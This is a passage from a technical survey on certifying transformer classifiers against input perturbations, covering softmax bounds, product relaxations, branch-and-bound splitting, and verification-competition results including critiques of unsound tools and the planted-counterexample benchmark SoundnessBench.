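The lower bound is valid because S′ is at least S. The upper bound is the chord of the reciprocal between its two extreme values. Wei and colleagues proved that these exponential-reciprocal (ER) bounds are never looser than the linear ones. The lower bound is convex in the scores and the upper bound is concave, so a convex solver can use both directly.

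Their second pair starts from the logarithm of the weight, log p_1 = −log S, which is concave in the scores. Drawing a chord of the exponential between log p_lo and log p_hi gives

p_1 ≤ p_lo + (p_hi − p_lo)·(−log S − log p_lo) / (log p_hi − log p_lo)

For the lower bound, they leave the numerator of softmax alone and replace each exponential in its denominator with the chord over that score's own range:

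p_1 ≥ exp(s_1) / (sum over k of the chord of exp(s_k))

These are the log-sum-exp (LSE) bounds. A variant of the lower bound, LSE*, first subtracts the score with the highest midpoint from the others. When one key dominates, the remaining differences are strongly negative. The exponential is nearly flat in that range, so a chord fits it well. Another lower bound, specific to two keys, interpolates log p_1 linearly between its extremes.

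The table shows all the bounds for the two-key case above, at the point where the true weight is 0.5:

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Linear, step by step | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| ER | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| LSE | 0.324 | 0.665 |

The LSE upper bound is always at least as tight as the ER one. Wei and colleagues proved the same for the lower bound only with two keys, and with more keys the ER bound is sometimes tighter. In tests on random score boxes, the step-by-step upper bound did worst on keys with small weights, which make up most of a long sequence. Its average error on those keys was at least ten times that of plain intervals.

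Attention also multiplies varying quantities together, and these products are hard to include in a convex program, so Wei and colleagues returned to linear bounds for transformers. They replaced each curved bound with its tangent plane at the midpoint of the score box. A plane tangent to a convex function never rises above it, so the result is still a valid lower bound. This approach improves on the older method because it linearizes once, after composing the steps, instead of at every step.

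They tested the planes on three digit classifiers with attention layers. The table gives the percentage of the first 500 test images certified for pixel changes of up to 5/256:

| Network (accuracy) | Linear | ER | LSE | LSE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (89.2%) | 67.8 | 79.2 | 73.8 | 81.2 |
| Medium (98.2%) | 30.0 | 62.4 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| Large (99%) | 13.0 | 29.4 | 29.6 | 41.2 |

The networks differ only in the size of their attention layers, and the two larger ones gained the most. Even so, at 6/256 the best method certified just 11.6% of images for the large network, up from 1.6%.

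On SST-2, a dataset of movie reviews labeled positive or negative, the new planes made little difference, raising the certified share by at most 2.2 percentage points. The model had 74% accuracy, and the perturbation changed the sentence's embedding. For the smallest perturbations, 0.02 and 0.04, all four methods certified the same share. At 0.16, the share rose from 26.4% to 28.2%. The softmax relaxation probably didn't cause most of the failures to certify on this dataset.

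The LSE* plane was best on digits, and the LSE plane was slightly better on reviews. Even on digits, LSE proved nine cases that LSE* did not. Since any valid proof is enough, a user with time to spare can try several planes.

### A relaxation of all scores at once, and a problem with it

*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) also treats softmax as one function of many variables, but constructs the planes directly. A weight always rises with its own score and falls with every other score, so its minimum over the box is at a known corner. The lower plane passes through that corner, and its slope for each score comes from varying only that score while holding the others at their corner values. This takes one slope calculation per score, whereas a case analysis of all the scores together would grow exponentially.

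The reported gains depend strongly on the model. For each setting, the researchers took ten correctly classified sentences and searched for the largest perturbation of each word's embedding that they could certify. On three-layer models trained on movie reviews, this certified radius was at most 9% larger than with the method of Shi and colleagues. On six-layer models trained on Yelp reviews, it was 1.45 to 2.91 times as large, with a similar running time.

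However, the published formula does not always give a valid bound. One counterexample has two keys, with s_1 between 0 and 2 and s_2 between −2 and 0. The weight of key 1 is lowest at s_1 = s_2 = 0, where it is 0.5. Raising s_1 alone to 2 increases the weight to 0.88, an average slope of 0.19, and lowering s_2 alone to −2 has the same effect. The formula uses both slopes, so at s_1 = 2 and s_2 = −2 it gives a lower bound of 0.5 + 4 × 0.19 = 1.26. This is above the true weight of 0.98 and above 1, the maximum for any weight.

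The mistake is to add the gains from raising s_1 and lowering s_2 as if they were independent. Once s_1 has risen, the weight is already close to 1, and lowering s_2 can add little more. The paper's general theorem, which uses smaller slopes, also fails, so the error is not just a misprint in the softmax formula. If both ranges have length 1 instead of 2, the theorem gives a lower bound of 0.893 at a point where the weight is 0.881.

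A verifier that uses an invalid lower bound can certify an input that has a counterexample. The original code is not public, so it is unclear whether the experiments used the formula as printed. Until that is known, the radii cannot be treated as guarantees, and the tangent planes of Wei and colleagues are the safer choice.

### Solving the score box exactly

All the methods so far approximate the weights before applying the coefficients c_j. Vertex-Softmax, the exact method of Rezazadeh and Davoodi, fixes the coefficients and minimizes the weighted sum itself.

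The first part of the proof shows that a minimum lies at a vertex of the box, where every score is at one of its limits. Write y_j = exp(s_j), so that the sum to minimize becomes

R = (c_1 y_1 + ... + c_K y_K) / (y_1 + ... + y_K)

Now vary one y_i and hold the rest fixed. Let A be the sum of c_j y_j over the other keys, and D the sum of their y_j. Then

R = (c_i y_i + A) / (y_i + D)

and its derivative is (c_i D − A) / (y_i + D)². The numerator does not contain y_i, so the derivative has the same sign over the whole range. R either rises throughout, falls throughout or stays constant, and moving y_i to one of its ends never increases it. Starting from any minimum and moving the scores to their ends one at a time leads to a vertex with the same value.

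A box with K scores has 2^K vertices, which is far too many to check for a long sequence. The second part of the proof reduces them to K + 1. Let ρ be the minimum of R. Since R ≥ ρ everywhere in the box, multiplying by the positive denominator gives

sum over j of (c_j − ρ) y_j ≥ 0

with equality at the minimum. The minimum of R therefore also minimizes this sum, whose terms can be minimized separately. If c_j is below ρ, the term is smallest when y_j is at its upper limit. If c_j is above ρ, it is smallest at the lower limit. If the two are equal, the term is zero and either limit will do.

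The value of ρ is unknown in advance, but that does not matter. After sorting the keys by coefficient, some number m of them, counted from the smallest, have their scores at the upper limit and the rest have theirs at the lower limit. Only K + 1 values of m are possible. The algorithm is short:

1. Sort the keys by c_j, from smallest to largest.
2. Subtract the largest u_j from every score limit. This leaves R unchanged and prevents the exponentials from overflowing.
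3. Compute running sums of exp(u_j) and c_j exp(u_j) from the left, and of exp(l_j) and c_j exp(l_j) from the right.
4. For each m from 0 to K, combine the sums into one value of R, and return the smallest.

Sorting dominates the running time, which grows as K log K. Running the same procedure on the negated coefficients and negating the result gives an upper bound.

In the running example the keys are already in order, and there are four candidates:

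| Keys with the score at its upper limit | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.733 |
| 1 | **0.425** |
| 1 and 2 | 0.595 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.733 |

The minimum is 0.425, and only key 1 has a coefficient below it, as the proof requires. The interval bounds are 0.339 without the sum-to-one constraint and 0.398 with it.

No method that uses only the coefficients and the score limits can give a tighter bound. Those inputs allow the vertex where the sum equals 0.425, so a lower bound above 0.425 would be wrong there.

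### Certified rates with the exact solver

To use this in a network, Rezazadeh and Davoodi built Vertex-CROWN. It takes the score box from CROWN. For each key, it computes a lower bound on the value's contribution to the margin and uses that bound as c_j. Replacing a contribution with its lower bound is safe because attention weights are never negative. The verifier then solves one small problem per query and adds up the results.

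They first tested it on image classifiers with a single attention layer and a linear output. The images are handwritten digits, cut into 16 or 49 patches that serve as tokens. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and ε is the largest change to any pixel. The rates count only images that the network classifies correctly without perturbation. There are up to 1,000 of these per training run for the binary model with 16 tokens, and up to 500 for the other two.

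| Model | ε | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 vs. 1, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 vs. 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 vs. 1, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 vs. 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The improvement on the binary task is large, but distinguishing 0s from 1s is about the easiest problem in image classification. With ten digits, the model is still almost entirely uncertified at ε = 0.03. The figures are averages over only two or three training runs.

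The gains shrink further when a residual connection and a ReLU network follow the attention layer. CROWN must then bound the later layers, and Vertex-CROWN builds its coefficients from that bound. Rezazadeh and Davoodi therefore compute both the ordinary CROWN bound and the Vertex-CROWN bound for each rival class and keep the higher. For clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) at ε = 0.02, this hybrid raised the certified rate from 5.6% to 14.0%. The rate is calculated over the first 100 test images in each of five runs, including those the network misclassifies, and the network's accuracy was 70.8%. For greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs at ε = 0.01, the certified rate rose from 0.4% to 2.6%, and the network's accuracy was 34.6%.

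The hybrid also takes about ten times as long as CROWN. On a digit model of this type, it took 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for CROWN. The sort and the running sums take an estimated 0.0002 seconds of the hybrid's time, and almost all the rest goes to bounding scores, values and later layers.

In one set of 24 synthetic problems on small attention blocks, Vertex-CROWN proved 15, while two other ways of using extra computation, alpha-CROWN and branch-and-bound with a ten-minute limit, each proved 12. Vertex-CROWN took 0.03 seconds on average, alpha-CROWN 1.5 and branch-and-bound 268. On a block with several heads and a residual connection, alpha-CROWN did better at ε = 0.03, certifying 41.0% against 33.7% for Vertex-CROWN. At ε = 0.05, Vertex-CROWN certified more, with 16.3% against 6.7%. The exact solver helps most when the score ranges are wide, which makes the softmax relaxation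 loose.

These results use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so the proofs hold only up to rounding error. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also describe a version that rounds every step in the safe direction. For the clothing images at ε = 0.02, no certified margin was within 0.0001 of zero, so rounding is unlikely to have changed a verdict.

### The slack that remains

An exact answer over the score box can still be far from the true minimum. On 600 synthetic problems with 16 keys, an attack found margins that were on average 0.63 above the lower bound from LSE. Solving the softmax step exactly reduced this gap only to 0.52. Part of the remaining gap may exist because the attack missed the worst input, but a better softmax bound cannot reduce the gap further unless it uses more information than the score box contains.

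One missing piece of information is how the scores move together. If the scores of keys 1 and 2 in the running example are always equal, the vertex with key 1 at its upper limit and key 2 at its lower limit can never occur, and the true minimum is 0.595 instead of 0.425.

Like Ataei's first-order certificate, the exact solver ignores the link between a key's weight and its value. Vertex-CROWN also ignores the links between queries, because it finds the worst case for each query separately and adds the results, although all the queries depend on the same input. In a tiny network with two queries, Rezazadeh and Davoodi traced 0.228 of the remaining gap to the independent score ranges and 0.151 to minimizing each query separately. Vertex-CROWN reduces each query to a single number, but ordinary CROWN retains some of these links because its bounds are linear functions of the input, so it helps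 to keep the better of the two bounds.

Some methods carry the links through the softmax. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) does so for controllers that choose among three options. If d_1 and d_2 are the differences between the two competing scores and score i, then

p_i = σ(−d_1 − log(1 + exp(d_2 − d_1)))

where σ is the sigmoid. Every nonlinear function here has a single input, so a polynomial with a known error can replace it. All three probabilities become polynomials in the same symbols, and subtracting one from another preserves the fact that when one rises, the others must fall. The purpose there is to bound the margin between two decisions, and a long attention row would need many more such steps.

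The other approach is to narrow the score box before the softmax. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (2026), propose adjustable linear bounds for the inner products in attention, including the query-key products that determine the scores. Narrower ranges help every method described here. In the running example, halving the width of each score range around its midpoint raises the exact minimum from 0.425 to 0.575.

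## Carrying bounds through a whole text encoder

To prove anything about a transformer's prediction, a verifier has to bound every operation between the input and the logits, including the softmax. The models in this section are small classifiers that label a review as positive or negative. Each encoder layer has a softmax attention part followed by a small ReLU network. Each part adds its output to its input (a residual connection) and then normalizes the sum.

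### From one word to a logit margin

Most later work on these classifiers builds on the method of Shi and colleagues. The classifier represents each word by an embedding, a vector of a few hundred numbers. The user chooses a norm, a radius ε and which words may change. If only the last word of the review "the service was slow" may change, the vector x for "slow" can move up to a distance ε from its original position x_0, while the other three vectors stay fixed.

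The verifier bounds every number in the network from below and above by linear functions of x. Whenever it needs an actual range, it minimizes or maximizes such a function over the ball. The minimum of w·x + b is

w·x_0 + b − ε·‖w‖

where the size ‖w‖ depends on the norm that limits x. It is the length of w for an l2 ball, the sum of the absolute entries for an l-infinity ball, and the largest absolute entry for an l1 ball. With w = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the perturbation can lower the value by 0.5, 0.7 or 0.4 respectively.

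The first encoder layer then takes seven steps:

1. Fixed matrices produce the queries, keys and values, so this step adds no error. Only those of "slow" vary.
2. Each attention score is a sum of products of query and key entries. The verifier bounds every product by a plane and adds up the planes.
3. A softmax relaxation turns the bounds on the scores into bounds on the weights.
4. The weights multiply the values, which requires the product planes again.
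5. The residual connection adds the layer's input. Because the bounds are still linear functions of x, terms can cancel here.
6. Normalization subtracts the mean of each vector and multiplies every entry by a fixed gain. This is linear only if the model leaves out the usual division by the standard deviation.
7. The ReLU network needs two lines for each unstable ReLU. A second residual connection and normalization follow.

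The verifier repeats these steps for the later layers, where every vector varies. The classifier then combines the positions into one vector and computes two logits, and the verifier computes a lower bound on their margin.

Researchers usually report the certified radius, the largest ε for which the proof succeeds. The true safe radius may be larger. To find the certified radius, Liu and colleagues start at 0.01, double the radius until the proof fails, and then search by bisection.

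CROWN's backward pass is slow in attention layers, where each position depends on every other and the verifier needs a matrix for each pair. Shi and colleagues therefore carry the bounds forward through attention, as functions of the perturbed words only, and go backward through the other layers. In a small test on Yelp reviews, with one word perturbed under the l1 norm, this took 24 seconds, compared with 141 for going backward through the whole network, and the average certified radius was 3.73 instead of 3.74. Going forward through the whole network took 13 seconds but reduced the radius to 2.17.

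### Bounding a product over a rectangle

Suppose a query entry x lies between 0 and 2 and a key entry y between 1 and 3. Expanding (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0, as in the first section, gives the upper plane 3x. Expanding (u_x − x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives another:

xy ≤ l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y = x + 2y − 2

| x, y | xy | 3x | x + 2y − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2, 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
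| 2, 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1, 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The first plane is exact when x = 0 or y = 3, and the second when x = 2 or y = 1. The two lower planes are x and 3x + 2y − 6.

Shi and colleagues proved that no single plane has a smaller average error over the rectangle than these, and that the two upper planes have the same average error, as do the two lower ones. The average error is the product of the two half-widths, here 1 × 1 = 1. If looser bounds in an earlier layer double both ranges, the average error quadruples.

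Since the two planes have the same average error, Shi and colleagues always use the first. But the smallest average error doesn't guarantee the best bound on the margin. Suppose later layers compute xy − 2x − y and the verifier must prove that the result is negative. Substituting one plane, 3x, for xy leaves x − y, and substituting the other leaves −x + y − 2. Both can reach 1, so neither proves the property. The average of the two planes, 2x + y − 1, does prove it, because substituting it gives −1 everywhere, which is also the true maximum.

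### Blending the two planes

The lower of the two upper planes is a better bound than either alone, but it is not linear, and following both planes for every product would multiply the cases exponentially. BuFFeT, the tool of Liu and colleagues, gets around this with a ReLU. If U_1 and U_2 are the two planes, then

min(U_1, U_2) = U_1 − ReLU(U_1 − U_2)

For any slope α between 0 and 1, ReLU(t) is at least αt. Replacing the ReLU by this line gives a plane again:

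(1 − α)U_1 + αU_2

Every such α gives a valid upper bound. Setting α to 0 gives the plane of Shi and colleagues, and setting it to 0.5 gives the average that worked in the example.

The faster version of BuFFeT sets α by a rule borrowed from ReLU networks. It sets α to 0 if the range of U_1 − U_2 extends further below 0 than above it, and to 1 if the range extends further above. The published rule does not cover ties, but a tie always occurs because the range over any rectangle is symmetric about 0, with the rectangle's area as its upper end. In the example, U_1 − U_2 = 2x − 2y + 2, which runs from −4 to 4. The gains reported for this version must come from something outside the formula, perhaps from how the code breaks ties or from a tighter range that links x and y.

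The slower version gives each product its own α and adjusts all the α values by gradient descent to raise the lower bound on the logit margin. It can stop once that bound is positive. In one Yelp case, BuFFeT proved the property after about 800 steps, while the method of Shi and colleagues could not prove it.

Huang and colleagues optimize the same blend of planes. They also try a second family, the tangent planes of a curved quadratic bound on xy. The curved bound's average error is two thirds of the best plane's, but this advantage disappears once the verifier takes a tangent. For any tangent plane on a given rectangle, some blend is at least as tight at every point. The blend also had the higher average certified radius in all 18 of their settings.

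### Certified radii on sentiment models

Shi and colleagues tested their method on ten correctly classified reviews per setting, changing one word at a time. For comparison, they tried every word in the vocabulary and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the label. The true safe radius cannot exceed that distance. The table gives averages for the l2 norm:

| Model | Interval arithmetic | Shi and colleagues | Nearest label-changing word |
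|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.0003 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.0003 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 3 layers | 0.0000000007 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Interval arithmetic is useless here even with one layer. The linear bounds work much better, but on Yelp the certified radius falls from 48% to 7% of the word distance as the encoder goes from one layer to three. The word distance hardly changes, so the drop probably comes more from looser bounds than from a more fragile model.

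Bonaert and colleagues then used a new kind of zonotope and reported average certified radii 28 times as large as the previous state of the art. The independent symbols of an ordinary zonotope describe a box well but a ball badly. In 256 dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around an l2 ball are 16 times as far from the center as the ball's surface. The multi-norm zonotope adds a group of symbols that share one l1 or l2 limit, so it can represent the ball exactly at the input.

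Huang and colleagues describe the zonotope method as faster than backward propagation but with no better results. The 28-fold gain seems to contradict this, probably because it is measured against the faster version of Shi and colleagues' method, which propagates bounds forward through attention.

Liu and colleagues compared BuFFeT with that faster version. On each dataset, they trained models with one, two, three and six layers and added TinyBERT, a compact pretrained encoder with four layers. Accuracy was about 81% to 83% on SST and 91% on Yelp. Each of the ten models had 140 tasks, for a total of 1,400, and each task allowed one word's embedding to move within an l1 ball.

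BuFFeT gained almost nothing with one layer. With six layers, its certified radius was up to 1.8 times that of the original method using the rule, and up to 3.6 times using gradient descent. On TinyBERT, the radius reached about 2.7 times the original. These are the best cases, not averages. The rule sometimes did worse than the original method, and gradient descent did worse in one task.

Its cost is time. The table shows the average time to find a certified radius on SST:

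| Model | Shi and colleagues | BuFFeT, rule | BuFFeT, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

Sixteen minutes for one word in one review is still practical for a few important cases. The tests did not include multi-norm zonotopes, so it is unclear which method a user with a six-layer model should prefer.

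Huang and colleagues' average gains are a useful check on the 3.6, since they optimized the same family of planes on models with up to three layers. On the three-layer Yelp model, the average l2 radius rose from 0.130 to 0.142. Across all settings, the average gain was at most about 10% on Yelp and 3% on SST. On the one-layer SST model, the fixed planes had the largest l1 radius for 22 of 50 word positions and the blend for 21. The blend includes the fixed planes as a special case, so it loses to them only when the optimization misses the best setting. Checking a single radius on a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds with the blend, compared with 21 for the fixed planes.

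Liu and colleagues also ran a small test that helps show whether to improve the product bounds or the softmax bounds first. On the three-layer SST model with a fixed radius, optimizing the product planes raised the lower bound on the margin by 0.46% on average. Replacing the softmax relaxation with the LSE bounds raised it by 1.18%, and doing both raised it by 1.61%. Improving the softmax bounds therefore helped more on this model, but all the gains were small. A fixed radius can also understate a method's benefit, because all the bounds are close together when the ranges are narrow.

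### Layer normalization without the division

Papers often present these networks as ordinary transformers, and the attention usually is ordinary. The layer normalization is not. The standard version computes, for each entry x_i of a vector with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

g_i(x_i − μ)/σ + b_i

where g_i and b_i are learned constants. Shi and colleagues removed the division by σ. Liu and colleagues did the same in their one- to six-layer models, and Huang and colleagues adopted the setup of Shi and colleagues.

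The reason is the lower bound on σ, which comes from the squared deviations (x_i − μ)². If a deviation can be either positive or negative, the verifier's linear lower bound on its square is 0. When this is true of many deviations, the lower bound on σ gets close to 0 too, even if the deviations can never all be 0 at once. Suppose σ is always near 1 but the verifier can prove only that it exceeds 0.05. The verifier's upper bound on a deviation of 1 after division by σ would then be 20.

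The effect on the one-layer Yelp model was large, again for one word and the l2 norm:

| Normalization | Accuracy | Average certified radius | Nearest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.7% | 0.019 | 15.4 |
| Without division | 91.5% | 0.483 | 1.0 |
| None | 91.4% | 0.447 | 0.9 |

The certified radius grew 25-fold, while accuracy fell by 0.2 points. But the radii are hard to compare because the distance to the nearest label-changing word fell from 15.4 to 1.0. Part of that drop may be due to scale, because dividing by σ largely cancels the size of the embeddings, so the standard model's embeddings can be larger. As a share of the word distance, the certified radius rose from 0.1% to 48%. This is better evidence than the 25-fold growth that the modified model is easier to verify, but it doesn't show that the model is more robust.

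These models also use ReLU in their feed-forward layers, whereas GPT-2, for example, uses the smooth function GELU. Anyone applying the published radii to a deployed model should first check both details.

### What a ball around a word covers

A certified radius of 0.483 guarantees that replacing a word with one whose embedding lies within 0.483 of the original cannot change the label, but there may be no such word. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball in embedding space may contain few meaningful words, which limits the proof's practical value for text. Most of the ball consists of vectors that don't correspond to any word, and the verifier can fail because of one of them.

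Embedding distance is also a poor measure of meaning. Words that appear in similar contexts can have similar embeddings, so "good" may be closer to "bad" than to "superb". The ball cannot represent inserting or deleting a word, since the number of vectors stays fixed.

If only one word can change, running the classifier on every candidate is a simpler way to get a guarantee about real words, and it is exact. Shi and colleagues found the nearest label-changing words this way. Enumeration becomes impractical when many words can change at once, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. A verifier can instead enclose the embeddings of each word's synonyms in a region, such as the smallest box that contains them, and let all the words vary together, so that one proof covers every combination.

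Bonaert and colleagues were the first to certify transformers against attacks that can replace every word of a long text with any of its synonyms. On word sequences where their method had a high success rate, checking every combination of synonyms would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. For a single first-layer head, Ataei's exact algorithm handles listed substitutions without an enclosing region.

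Balls are still useful for comparing words within a text. Shi and colleagues divided each word's certified radius by the length of its embedding and took the word with the smallest result as the most important. SST includes human ratings of single words from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive), with 2 as neutral. Across 100 reviews, the most important words by this measure were on average 0.57 from neutral, compared with 0.47 for words chosen by the size of the gradient. The least important words averaged 0.01 from neutral by this measure and 0.40 by gradient size.

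Image and audio inputs are already continuous measurements, and a small ball around each one contains the slightly noisy versions that a user would want a proof to cover.

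## Running branch-and-bound on vision transformers and checking the verdict

The branch-and-bound method in the first section splits only ReLUs, and an attention head contains none. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, by Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), extends the method to smooth operations. Their tool, GenBaB, is now part of alpha-beta-CROWN. They tested it on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a text model processes words.

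### Splitting products and exponentials

GenBaB begins with ordinary bound propagation and splits only if that fails. To split, it picks a number inside the network that is known to lie in [l, u] and creates two subproblems, one with the range [l, p] and the other with [p, u]. It can pick any number that feeds a nonlinear operation. In an attention head, these numbers include the entries of the queries and keys, the scores that enter the exponentials, the inputs of the division, and the weights and values.

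Splitting reduces the error of some operations faster than others. Halving an exponential's input range cuts its error roughly fourfold, but halving the range of one factor in a product only halves the average error of a plane that bounds the product. If a query entry and a key entry both lie between −1 and 1, the plane's average error is 1. Splitting the query entry's range at 0 reduces the average error to 0.5 in each of two subproblems, and splitting the key entry's range as well reduces it to 0.25 in each of four.

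One query entry contributes to that query's scores for every key, so a single split can tighten many products. However, to save time, GenBaB doesn't recompute the ranges of later values after a split. Splitting a query entry therefore improves the planes for the products, but the bounds on the exponentials still use the score ranges from the first run. To tighten the softmax bounds, GenBaB has to split the scores.

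### Choosing the split point in advance

A ReLU has one sensible split point, 0. A smooth function has no such point, and the middle of the range is often not the best choice. GenBaB looks for the point p that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines:

area(p) = ∫ from l to p of (upper_1 − lower_1) dx + ∫ from p to u of (upper_2 − lower_2) dx

Splitting an input interval gives each part its own pair of bounding lines. For exp(x) between 0 and 2, with a chord above the curve and the tangent at the midpoint below, the area between the lines is 2.95 without a split and 0.78 with a split at 1. The best split, at about 1.16, gives 0.72. It lies to the right of the middle because the slope of exp(x) changes faster there.

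GenBaB solves this problem once per model because solving it at every split would take too long. It stores the best points for ranges between −5 and 5 in a table, and building the table took 746 seconds for a vision transformer. During verification, GenBaB looks up the closest stored range and uses the midpoint if the table gives no valid point.

### Estimating which split will help most

A network has thousands of candidates, and computing the new bound for each would take too long. GenBaB uses an estimate. Suppose that after a trial split of the value v, the backward pass has reached v and gives

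margin ≥ a·v + c

During the first run, GenBaB saved linear bounds on v in terms of the network's input x. Substituting one of them into the lower bound on the margin skips all the layers between v and the input. The result is a function of x alone, whose minimum over the ball has a closed formula. For example, if the margin is at least 2v − 1 and the saved bound is v ≥ x + 0.4, the margin is at least 2x − 0.2. With x between −0.1 and 0.1, the estimate for this subproblem is −0.4.

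An older heuristic for ReLU networks stops before v and ignores the linear term. On a network with sine activations, the verifier proved 9 of 100 hard queries with the older heuristic and 56 with the new one. Adding the precomputed split points raised this to 60. Choosing which value to split therefore mattered much more than choosing where to split it, at least on that network.

### What completeness means for smooth operations

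The completeness argument for ReLU networks does not carry over to exponentials and products, and Shi and colleagues state no completeness theorem for GenBaB.

A weaker guarantee is possible in principle. If the true minimum margin is a positive number δ, the proof succeeds once the total relaxation error in every subproblem is below δ. To reach that point, the verifier must keep splitting every range that contributes to the error, and the number of subproblems can grow exponentially. If the minimum margin is exactly 0, the search may never end.

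When a property is false, the subproblem that contains the counterexample never gets a positive lower bound, however often the verifier splits it. With ReLUs, the verifier can solve the last linear subproblem exactly and read off the counterexample. With smooth operations, it needs an attack or a lucky sample to find one. Otherwise it runs until the time limit, so a timeout is no evidence either way.

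### Results on vision transformers

The main experiment used four small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 to resist attacks. Each query allowed pixel changes of up to 1/255 and had a time limit of 300 seconds. The researchers first removed the images that plain CROWN could prove robust and those for which an attack found a counterexample. The table gives the number of proofs among the remaining queries. DeepT, the zonotope tool of Bonaert and colleagues, does not split.

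| Model | Queries | DeepT | Alpha-beta-CROWN, no splits | ReLU splits only | All splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Splitting raised the number of proofs from 22 to 242 out of 300. Splitting only the ReLUs, which are in the feed-forward layers outside the attention heads, gave 235. Also splitting the inputs of all the other operations, including softmax and the query-key products, added just seven more.

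The attention bounds may still be loose. A verifier with limited time gains more from splitting ReLUs because one split makes a ReLU exact. The 58 queries may remain open because of the attention bounds, or they may have counterexamples that the attack missed. Many vision transformers use GELU instead of ReLU, and GenBaB cannot make a GELU exact with one split.

Attention has more influence in the digit classifiers of Wei and colleagues. On the largest one, with pixel changes of up to 0.02, alpha-beta-CROWN without splits proved 176 of 500 images robust. Wei and colleagues had proved 206, also without splits, by using better softmax planes. GenBaB raised the count from 176 to 232, out of at most 482 images that could be robust. On the medium network, it raised the count from 388 to 455, out of at most 479. GenBaB can use any linear relaxation, so it could combine splits with the better softmax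 planes. Vertex-CROWN beat branch-and-bound on some small attention blocks, which also suggests that splitting does not remove the need for a good softmax bound.

### The competition's vision-transformer benchmark

The alpha-beta-CROWN team turned this work into a benchmark for the annual verification competition in 2023, and the 2026 competition still used it. It has two models, both trained on CIFAR-10:

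| | Two-layer model | Three-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Largest pixel change in training | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Interval-bound term in the training loss | none | small |
| Accuracy without an attack | 59.78% | 62.21% |

These networks are tiny, with about 70,000 parameters, and use batch normalization instead of layer normalization. Batch normalization uses a mean and variance fixed during training, so it is linear when the network runs and avoids the division that made text encoders hard to verify. A proof for these models is weak evidence of how a verifier would handle a standard vision transformer.

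Each query allows every pixel to change by up to 1/255 and has a time limit of 100 seconds. The team removed images for which an attack with 1,000 random starts found a counterexample, as well as images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify. It then drew 100 of the remaining images for each model.

Because this filtering removes both the easy proofs and the known failures, a score on the benchmark measures what a tool adds to CROWN. The score is not a certified rate, so solving 60% of the queries does not mean proving robustness for 60% of the test images. SuperSimple, a baseline that runs an attack and then CROWN and alpha-CROWN without any splits, solved none of the 200 queries in 2026.

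The filter also makes wrong proofs hard to catch, because the competition can penalize a false claim of robustness only if some tool produces a counterexample. With nearly all the known counterexamples gone, a program that answered "robust" to every query without computing anything could get full marks. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that it may not reveal unsound verifiers.

### Scores in 2026 and earlier years

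Ladner and colleagues report these results for 2026, out of 200 queries:

| Tool | Solved |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

The tools reported robustness for every query they solved, and none found a counterexample. Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and it finished second overall in the competition.

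ACT's perfect score could be correct, since all 200 properties may be true. But ACT came tenth overall, and on a benchmark of convolutional networks for CIFAR-100, it proved 35 properties while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 127. On other benchmarks, it received ten penalties for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The competition has no way to check the 77 proofs that put ACT ahead of alpha-beta-CROWN here. Until someone checks them, 123 is the safer estimate of how many properties current tools can prove on this benchmark.

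In 2023, the Marabou team also claimed a proof for every query. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the result later proved unsound because of problems with an external solver. So although the raw scores are perfect in both 2023 and 2026, they are no real evidence that either year's leader had solved the benchmark.

Tool support is a better sign of progress. The versions of Marabou and PyRAT entered in 2024 could not handle the vision transformers that Zhou and colleagues gave them. By 2025, PyRAT's developers listed transformers among its supported architectures (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026, PyRAT solved 70 queries.

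### Testing a verifier with planted counterexamples

If a query has a known counterexample, a verifier that reports it as proved has a bug. The counterexample must be hard to find, because most verifiers run a quick attack first and never reach the proof code if the attack succeeds. SoundnessBench is a set of 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples that Zhou and colleagues planted during training.

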